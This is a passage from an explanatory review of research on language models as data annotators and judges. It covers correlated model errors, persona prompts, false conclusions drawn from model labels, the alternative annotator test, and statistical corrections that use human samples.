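Language models also often give the same wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87%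 of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Random choice is a weak baseline because writers of multiple-choice questions try to include a tempting wrong answer that people would also tend to pick. An error in the answer key would also make every well-informed model "wrong" in the same way. But neither explanation easily accounts for all the results on ChaosNLI, where the most common human answer counts as correct. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli's nine models had only 2.7 effective votes.

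Some published correlations don't measure shared error. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 models that scored chatbot answers, and infers a maximum of 1.4 to 2 effective votes. But these correlations are between the scores themselves, and two excellent judges would give similar scores because both were right.

### Models from different companies, and models with personas

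The evidence is mixed on whether using models from different companies reduces shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product data, and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The whole panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet it outperformed every individual judge. In Kohli's experiment, the correlation was almost as high across families (0.39) as within them (0.44), and each of the three most similar pairs had models from two different companies.

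Better models may make the problem worse. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even after accounting for shared developers and, where they had the data, shared architecture and size. Li and colleagues could improve both the accuracy and the diversity of a panel by replacing one or two of its most accurate models with weaker ones, because the leading models duplicated each other. Choosing such a panel requires human labels to test it against.

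Another approach gives one model several personas, such as "a Black woman" or "a man with a college degree". Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 models on ratings of how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. They took the probability each model gave to each of the five points on the scale and compared this distribution with the ratings of people from that group. Without a persona, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated annotators.

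Among the 12 models trained to follow instructions, giving the model a persona improved the match with human ratings for five, made no difference for two and worsened it for five. Personas tended to improve the match with white annotators and men, and to worsen it with Black and Asian annotators and women. The largest drop for a single trait was in offensiveness ratings, where models answering as a Black annotator were about 0.3 of a scale point further from Black annotators' ratings than they were without a persona.

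The models' ratings exaggerated real differences between groups and showed others that were absent from the human ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.05 more offensive than the overall average, but a Black persona raised the models' ratings by 0.08. Women's ratings were almost average, but a female persona raised the models' ratings by 0.04. The group distributions rest on little data, since each text had about six ratings in total. Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the group comparisons with measures less sensitive to sparse data and found the same pattern.

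For 11 of the models, the researchers could also test the base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Personas improved the results of ten of these, so the researchers suspect that later training teaches models to act out an expectation about a group. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) likewise found that persona prompts gave less consistent results than other prompts, and often the worst results.

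Models still disagree with each other. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models from two families label chatbot answers about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe. Every pair disagreed on 10–20% of the answers, so switching models could change thousands of labels in a large dataset. The paper cites earlier findings that people disagree even more than models on safety tasks, so a panel of models would probably make the public look more united than it is.

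### Sharing errors while disagreeing where people do

These results can be true even though Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed about three times as much on texts that divided human coders. Suppose, for example, that half of a set of yes-or-no items are easy and each model gets 5% of them wrong, while the other half are hard and each model gets 50% wrong. Suppose also that the models' errors are independent within each half.

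Two models will disagree on 9.5% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones, so their disagreement is a good way to identify the hard items. But because the same items are hard for all the models, their errors have a correlation of 0.25 across the whole set, and nine such models count as only three independent votes.

Real models also share mistakes that difficulty does not explain. Kohli calculated how accurate the majority vote of the nine models would have been on MNLI if their errors were independent. The actual majority was 22 percentage points less accurate. Differences in human disagreement across items explained 7% of that gap, or 14% when the items were grouped more finely. Some misreadings must therefore be common among models but not among people. The models may all agree on such items, so checking for disagreement would not reveal the error.

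Disagreement among models can be a poor guide to any one text even when averages over many texts differ by a factor of three. In Kohli's data, the correlation between the spread of the models' votes and the spread of human votes was 0.30. Even when models split on the same items as people, they may split in different proportions.

Disagreement among models is therefore more useful for choosing which cases people should review than for describing human opinion. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six models label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions using an early codebook. Experts then labelled cases on which the models strongly disagreed and explained their reasons, and a language model revised the codebook accordingly. Models using the revised codebook matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% when using a codebook that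 experts had developed over six months. The researchers chose models from different companies because, in a preliminary test, agreement depended more on the underlying model than on its persona.

### Imitating particular annotators

A model might reproduce a range of answers better if it learned from real annotators instead of descriptions of groups. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* with the four annotators of the VariErr inference items and the four who rated paraphrases for the 2025 shared task. All eight had explained their labels, so the models had to produce a label and an explanation in the style of a given person.

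The researchers first checked whether the annotators had recognisable habits. A simple classifier given one VariErr label and its explanation could tell which of the four annotators had written it 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. It was right 96.4% of the time when given the average of 50 annotations by the same person. One annotator, for example, chose "neutral" more often than the others, and another wrote longer explanations. Single annotations mostly reflect the item, and personal patterns become clear only across many annotations.

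Prompts containing 50 of a person's earlier annotations, a written profile of the person, or both gave limited and unstable results. Training a separate add-on to the model for each annotator worked better. Chen and colleagues made the imitations even more recognisable by then training the model to prefer the target annotator's response to another annotator's response to the same item. For the inference task, both responses in each pair had the same label, so this step mainly taught the model how the person explains a choice. A recognisable style is weak evidence that the model would choose the same label as the person on a new item.

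The weakness of prompting may also be specific to these small models, which had three or four billion parameters. The winning system in the 2025 shared task was a larger model that relied on annotators' earlier labels in its prompt.

Oesterling and colleagues fitted simple rules to the labels of each of the 123 people who had rated the DICES conversations, such as a rule that certain topics make an answer unsafe, and compared these with rules fitted to the experts' gold labels. Some annotators had misread the instructions and marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others had objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting a harmful statement, which is a defensible view on a point the instructions left open. A label distribution would count both groups as votes for "unsafe", so a model that matched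 it perfectly would reproduce the misreading along with the opinion.

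## Whether conclusions drawn from model labels hold

Researchers usually collect labels to compare something, such as how often politicians from two parties insult their opponents. Such a comparison can be wrong even when a model labels nearly every text correctly.

Suppose two parties have each posted 1,000 messages, 200 of them uncivil. A model misses 50 of party A's uncivil messages and wrongly flags 50 of party B's civil ones.

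| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of uncivil messages | 20% | 20% |
| Share according to the model | 15% | 25% |
| Accuracy of the model | 95% | 95% |

The model's labels show a gap of 10 percentage points where there is none. The standard error of the gap is about 1.8 points, so the gap would be highly significant in an ordinary test. Adding more messages would shrink the standard error but leave the false gap at 10 points, making it look even more significant. If the model's 100 errors had been spread evenly, with 25 misses and 25 false alarms for each party, its labels would have shown no gap.

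Errors unrelated to party instead shrink the measured gap between the parties. If the true shares are 30% and 20%, and the model mislabels a tenth of both civil and uncivil messages, it will report 34% and 26%, a gap of 8 points instead of 10. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) draws the same distinction between large, systematically correlated errors, which make an estimate inconsistent (more data will not bring it to the right value), and small, nearly random ones, which mainly shrink it. Accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) adds that models differ in their errors, so a study's result can depend on which model the researcher chose.

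### Testing 2,361 hypotheses with 18 models

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often conclusions drawn from model labels are wrong. The title refers to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result, but the term also covers wrong conclusions reached by accident.

The researchers took 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, some of them from Gilardi and colleagues' 2023 comparison. Eighteen models labelled the texts, using five to seven prompts per task, and produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion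 as wrong if the model's labels produced a significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels produced, or reversed its direction.

| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
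| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The false positive rate is a percentage of the hypotheses where no difference exists, and the other two error rates are percentages of those where a difference does exist. The combined risk is half the sum of the three rates, so the headline figure of 31% applies to a researcher who tests equal numbers of true and false hypotheses.

In the table, GPT-4o's labels led to a false positive 26% of the time, while random labels did so only 8% of the time, close to the 5% that the test allows. Random mistakes rarely create a difference between groups, so GPT-4o's mistakes must often have been related to the groups, as in the example of the two parties.

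Better labels reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but did not remove it. On one essay-coding task, a model and prompt with an F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant effect in the right direction, the estimated effect size was off by about 40% on average. In an analysis of what predicted wrong conclusions, F1 accounted for 7.7% of the explained variation and prompt style for about 0.1%. All the factors together explained only 15% of the total variation, so they give researchers little help in predicting whether their own conclusions are wrong.

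A dishonest researcher could easily produce a false finding by trying different models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. This is partly because 18 models and five prompts give 90 attempts, but the figure was still 70% with only the seven best models. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choice of models and prompts in advance and report the results of all of them.

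### Whether the human labels were a fair standard

These figures depend on the human labels being correct, so some of the models' "errors" could be defensible readings. Baumann and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing texts on which annotators disagreed. That makes the result more worrying, because the models made errors on texts that people had found clear. But the researchers could not do this for 14 of the 37 tasks, which had only one label per text. A few of these tasks had an independently known answer, such as the party of a tweet's author. In the others, a model's label may have differed from that of one person with whom a second person would also have disagreed.

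Baumann and colleagues also report no significant correlation between human agreement and the risk of a wrong conclusion. They conclude that high agreement among people is no reason to trust a model, which is sensible, but their test is weak. Of the 22 tasks with an agreement score, 17 have a Krippendorff's alpha of exactly 1, because the researchers had already removed the disagreements. The correlation therefore depends on how the other five tasks compare with those 17, and it can't show whether models are riskier on text that people disagree about.

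The sharp cut-off for significance is another difficulty. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the second result counts as a missed effect even though the two estimates may be almost the same. The false positive rate approached 70% for hypotheses close to the cut-off, but it stayed high further away too, so the cut-off explains only part of the problem.

The study also doesn't compare its results with those of a second team of human annotators using the same codebook. A second team would overturn some of the first team's conclusions, and nobody knows how many. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, make this objection to an earlier study that compared several models with a single pool of crowd workers. A fair comparison would also use several pools of workers.

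### Results with newer models

The best models in Baumann and colleagues' study were GPT-4o and open models of a similar age. They had to answer in at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words), which left no room for reasoning. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4, on three political science datasets. They ran the same regression with the human labels and with labels from ten combinations of model and prompt.

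The worst results came from a set of nearly 2,900 tweets by US legislators. With human labels, Republicans were less uncivil than Democrats in a regression that adjusted for chamber and gender. All ten sets of model labels gave the opposite result, which was statistically significant in eight cases. On newspaper articles about political threats, GPT-5.5 with worked examples came close to the human result, while Llama and Mistral overstated the trend. On campaign advertisements, the best models matched the human result and others exaggerated it. Newer models have therefore not removed the problem, though three datasets are too few to estimate how common it is.

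RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, reproduced the human result on the tweets. As on GoEmotions, it had an advantage because it was trained on human labels from the same dataset, while the language models were given only instructions and, in some runs, a few examples. The language models may have misjudged the tweets, or they may have applied a different but reasonable idea of incivility that fits Republican tweets more often. The regression doesn't show which. A political scientist who had defined incivility carefully could check by reading a sample of the disputed tweets against the definition.

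### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers one of several proposed safeguards, a test of whether a model may replace a human annotator. The test requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one person at a time and asks who is closer to the remaining people, the model or the person left out. For an item $i$ with $m$ annotators, the model's score when person $j$ is left out is the share of the others it matches:

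$$S_i(f,j) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \mathbf{1}\{f_i = h_{ik}\}$$

Here $f_i$ is the model's label and $h_{ik}$ is the label from person $k$. Person $j$ gets a score in the same way. $\rho_j^f$ is the share of items on which the model scores at least as well as the person, and $\rho_j^h$ is the share on which the person scores at least as well as the model, so ties count for both. The model wins against person $j$ if a statistical test supports

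$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

Calderon and colleagues include the allowance $\varepsilon$ because people cost more than a model. They set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. A model passes if it wins against at least half of the people, after a correction for running several tests.

The allowance is generous. Suppose the model and an expert tie on 70 of 100 items, the model is closer to the other annotators on 12, and the expert is closer on 18. This gives a $\rho_j^f$ of 0.82 and a $\rho_j^h$ of 0.88. Although the expert did better, the model wins with an allowance of 0.2 (p = 0.006), but would not win with an allowance of 0.1.

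Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Results also varied within datasets. In photographs of skin lesions, every model they tested passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical.

Passing can also mean very little when the human labels are unreliable, as they were in the study of TED talks. In another dataset, crowd workers chose one of 16 relationships between two words, and two workers agreed only 33% of the time. GPT-4o passed on that dataset although it matched the majority on 38% of the items.

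The test also favours the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that when labels are categories, the ideal annotator always gives the majority label. A model that does this ties with the left-out person if they chose the majority label. If they chose another label, the model matches more of the remaining people than they do. An annotator with a consistent minority reading therefore loses to this model on every item where they differ from the majority. The paper proposes a modified test for subjective tasks that accounts for minority opinions.

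Many projects can't run the original test because different people label different items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) instead repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks that agreement among the labels does not fall by more than an accepted margin. About 100 items are often enough. Like the original test, this version favours the majority.

Neither test accounts for how the labels will be used. The model in the two-party example was right 95% of the time, so it could easily pass against ordinary annotators, but its labels would still produce the false gap. Baumann and colleagues found in their own data that passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee a correct conclusion.

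### Correcting the result with a human sample

Another approach leaves the model's labels as they are and corrects the final estimate. In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model labels all $N$ texts and people label a random sample of $n$. The estimate is the model's average plus the average gap between people and model in the sample:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} (Y_i - \hat Y_i)$$

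$\hat Y_i$ is the model's label for text $i$ and $Y_i$ is the human one, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

Suppose a model labels 10,000 texts and answers "yes" on 30%. People then label a random 500 of them. On 45 of these, the model answered "yes" and the person "no", and on 10 the reverse. The average difference, person minus model, is (10 − 45)/500, or −0.07, so the corrected estimate is 0.30 − 0.07 = 0.23.

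The correction works however biased the model is, as long as the sample is random. In the two-party example, a separate sample from each party would show that the model's share is about 5 points too low for party A and 5 points too high for party B, and correcting for these errors would remove the false gap. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that the correction is not guaranteed to work if researchers instead check the most recent or most ambiguous texts.

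The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 100 human labels per party, the standard error of the corrected gap would be about 3 points, and a real gap of 5 points would go undetected more often than not. The uncorrected labels gave a standard error of only 1.8 points, but the estimate itself was wrong.

Model labels can make an estimate less precise than the human sample alone. The uncertainty of the corrected estimate depends on how much $Y_i - \hat Y_i$ varies, while the uncertainty from human labels alone depends on how much $Y_i$ varies. In the example with 500 human labels, the standard error is about 1.5 points with the model and 1.9 without it. But if only 5% of texts are truly "yes", and the model misses a fifth of those and wrongly flags another 9% of all texts, the corrected estimate has a standard error about 40% larger than with the same human labels alone, even though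 the model is right on 90% of the texts.

Design-based supervised learning, from Egami and colleagues, adds a step. It uses the human sample to learn how the model's label and other known facts about a text, such as its author's party, predict the human label. It then corrects that prediction, $g_i$, in the same way:

$$\tilde Y_i = g_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - g_i)$$

The formula has the same form as Nakamura and colleagues' correction for ambiguous texts. $S_i$ again marks the texts that people labelled, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that a text was among them. The prediction for each text comes from a version of the model that has not seen that text's human label, so the label cannot influence the prediction.

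### What the corrections cost in practice

Baumann and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning and a related method that sends people more of the texts a model seems likely to get wrong. Replacing some model labels with human ones, without further correction, left the false positive rate at 30–38%. The related method lowered it to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially. But the corrected analyses missed real effects far more often, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only the human labels worked best on average, with a combined risk of about 20%.

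A correction can be valid and still not be worth using, as the tweets about incivility show. With human labels for a random tenth of the tweets, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera compared the width of the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the parties.

| Labels used | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| Human sample only | 0.25 |
| Human sample and the best language model, corrected | 0.30 |
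| Human sample and the worst language model, corrected | 0.46 |
| Human labels for every tweet | 0.08 |

The correction fixed the reversed sign with every model, but each of these two models made the estimate less certain than the human sample alone. The researchers then combined three open models, weighting each by how well it predicted the human labels. This made the interval 23% narrower than with the best single model, which they present as a substantial gain. But the interval was indistinguishable from the one for the human sample alone, so on this task the three models added nothing to the human labels.

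*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* is more optimistic, advising that expert labels for 5–10% of the texts are enough to both correct bias and improve precision. But a percentage is a poor guide, because precision depends mainly on the number of human labels. Labeling 10% of the tweets gave fewer than 300 labels, while labeling 10% of 100,000 texts would give 10,000.

Researchers usually keep only the label a model chooses. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, found that they can improve the correction with little extra work by using the model's probability for each label instead. Suppose a model gives "hate speech" a probability of 0.55 for one comment and 0.99 for another. As labels, both become 1. If people would call the first comment hate speech 55% of the time, the average squared gap between the human label and the model's output is 0.45 with the label and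 about 0.25 with the probability. Smaller gaps make the correction more precise.

They tested three recent models on hate speech, protest events and opinion in news sentences. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, in the regression results based on Claude Sonnet 5's labels.

| Method | Hate speech, 300 comments labelled by people | Protest events, 450 labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
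| Human labels only | 5.23 | 5.19 |
| Prediction-powered correction of labels | 5.67 | 5.34 |
| Prediction-powered correction of probabilities | 4.84 | 4.38 |
| Design-based correction of labels | 4.81 | 4.26 |
| Design-based correction of probabilities | 4.66 | 4.09 |

Directly correcting the labels again did worse than using human labels alone, but it did better than human labels when the model's probabilities were kept. The probabilities added less to design-based supervised learning, because its learned step had already discounted the model's mistakes. With probabilities, that method had 8–21% less error than human labels alone across all three datasets and models, though part of this improvement may come from the other information it used, such as which website a comment came from.

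Using the probabilities modestly reduced the number of human labels needed, by about 6–12% for opinion and protest events and 0–6% for hate speech. Storing them takes almost no resources. Without any human correction, the probabilities did better than the labels in only five of nine comparisons, so they can't replace a human sample.

### Whose labels define the answer

Each of these remedies measures the model against human labels. Wang and Li acknowledge that a correction can't remove errors that the human labels share. Suppose the model labels both parties' messages perfectly, but the human coders dislike party B and wrongly call 5% of its messages uncivil. The correction will then create a 5-point gap between the parties that the model's labels did not contain.

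A correction also needs one human value per text, so the researcher must decide how to treat disagreement. Suppose every text in a collection divides readers 60–40 in favour of "no". The corrected share of "yes" is 0% if the human sample contains majority votes from large panels, and 40% if it contains one randomly chosen person's label for each text. Both corrections are statistically valid, but they estimate different things. Researchers can avoid choosing by reporting a range between the extremes, as Nakamura and colleagues do for ambiguous texts.

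Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study this problem for judges, meaning models that rate other models' answers. Developers usually choose the judge that agrees most often with the majority human rating. Guerdan and colleagues argue that this can select the wrong judge when raters must give a single rating even though they find more than one reasonable.

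Suppose 100 people rate a comment. Twenty think only "toxic" is reasonable, 40 think only "not toxic" is, and 40 would accept either. If those last 40 choose "not toxic" when forced to pick one, the vote is 80–20 against "toxic", although 60 people would accept that rating. A judge with the same spread of views that picks "toxic" whenever either rating is acceptable will answer "toxic" 60% of the time. Measured against the majority label, its most common answer is an error, while a judge that never accepts "toxic" is scored as correct. But if a platform wants to hide any comment that most people could reasonably call toxic, the first judge's most common answer leads to the right decision.

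Nobody can recover the 60% from the forced votes, because the same 80–20 split would appear if 80 people had firmly rejected "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that even when raters make no careless mistakes, the acceptable answers can be worked out only if the options cover every case, for example by including "maybe" for people who accept both. Alternatively, researchers can ask raters to mark every answer they find reasonable. In simulations, one rating per item with complete options worked as well for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without them.

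In their early test on real comments, the researchers had to guess what share of the people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", because the dataset contained only forced choices. If the share was 30%, the usual method picked Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose decisions matched people's on 55% of the comments, although Mistral Small's matched on 84%. If the share was 20% or less, Sonnet 3.5 was the better of the two, and the usual method chose correctly.

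The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The usual method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with ratings that allowed several answers. Since 31% is the maximum, the choice of method may matter little on some tasks.

Disagreement among people also affects how good a language model appears to be as a judge. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, had five people rate each of about 30,000 model-written replies in conversations. Agreement among the raters was low, with an average kappa of 0.33. The researchers grouped the replies by how many raters had chosen the most common rating and measured how well model judges agreed with that rating.

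| People who chose the most popular rating | Judge rating from 1 to 5 | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Three or four | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All five | 0.63 | 0.93 |

Subasic and colleagues conclude that human disagreement is a valid measure of an item's difficulty. It is also a sign that the standard is weak, because when only two of five people chose the winning rating, a judge that chooses a different one is in the same position as the other three people. Disagreement can't explain the last row, where the judge using the five-point scale still fell far short of matching the ratings that everyone had chosen. A developer can see that fault by reporting the unanimous items separately, whereas a single average would rise or fall with the number of contested items in the test.
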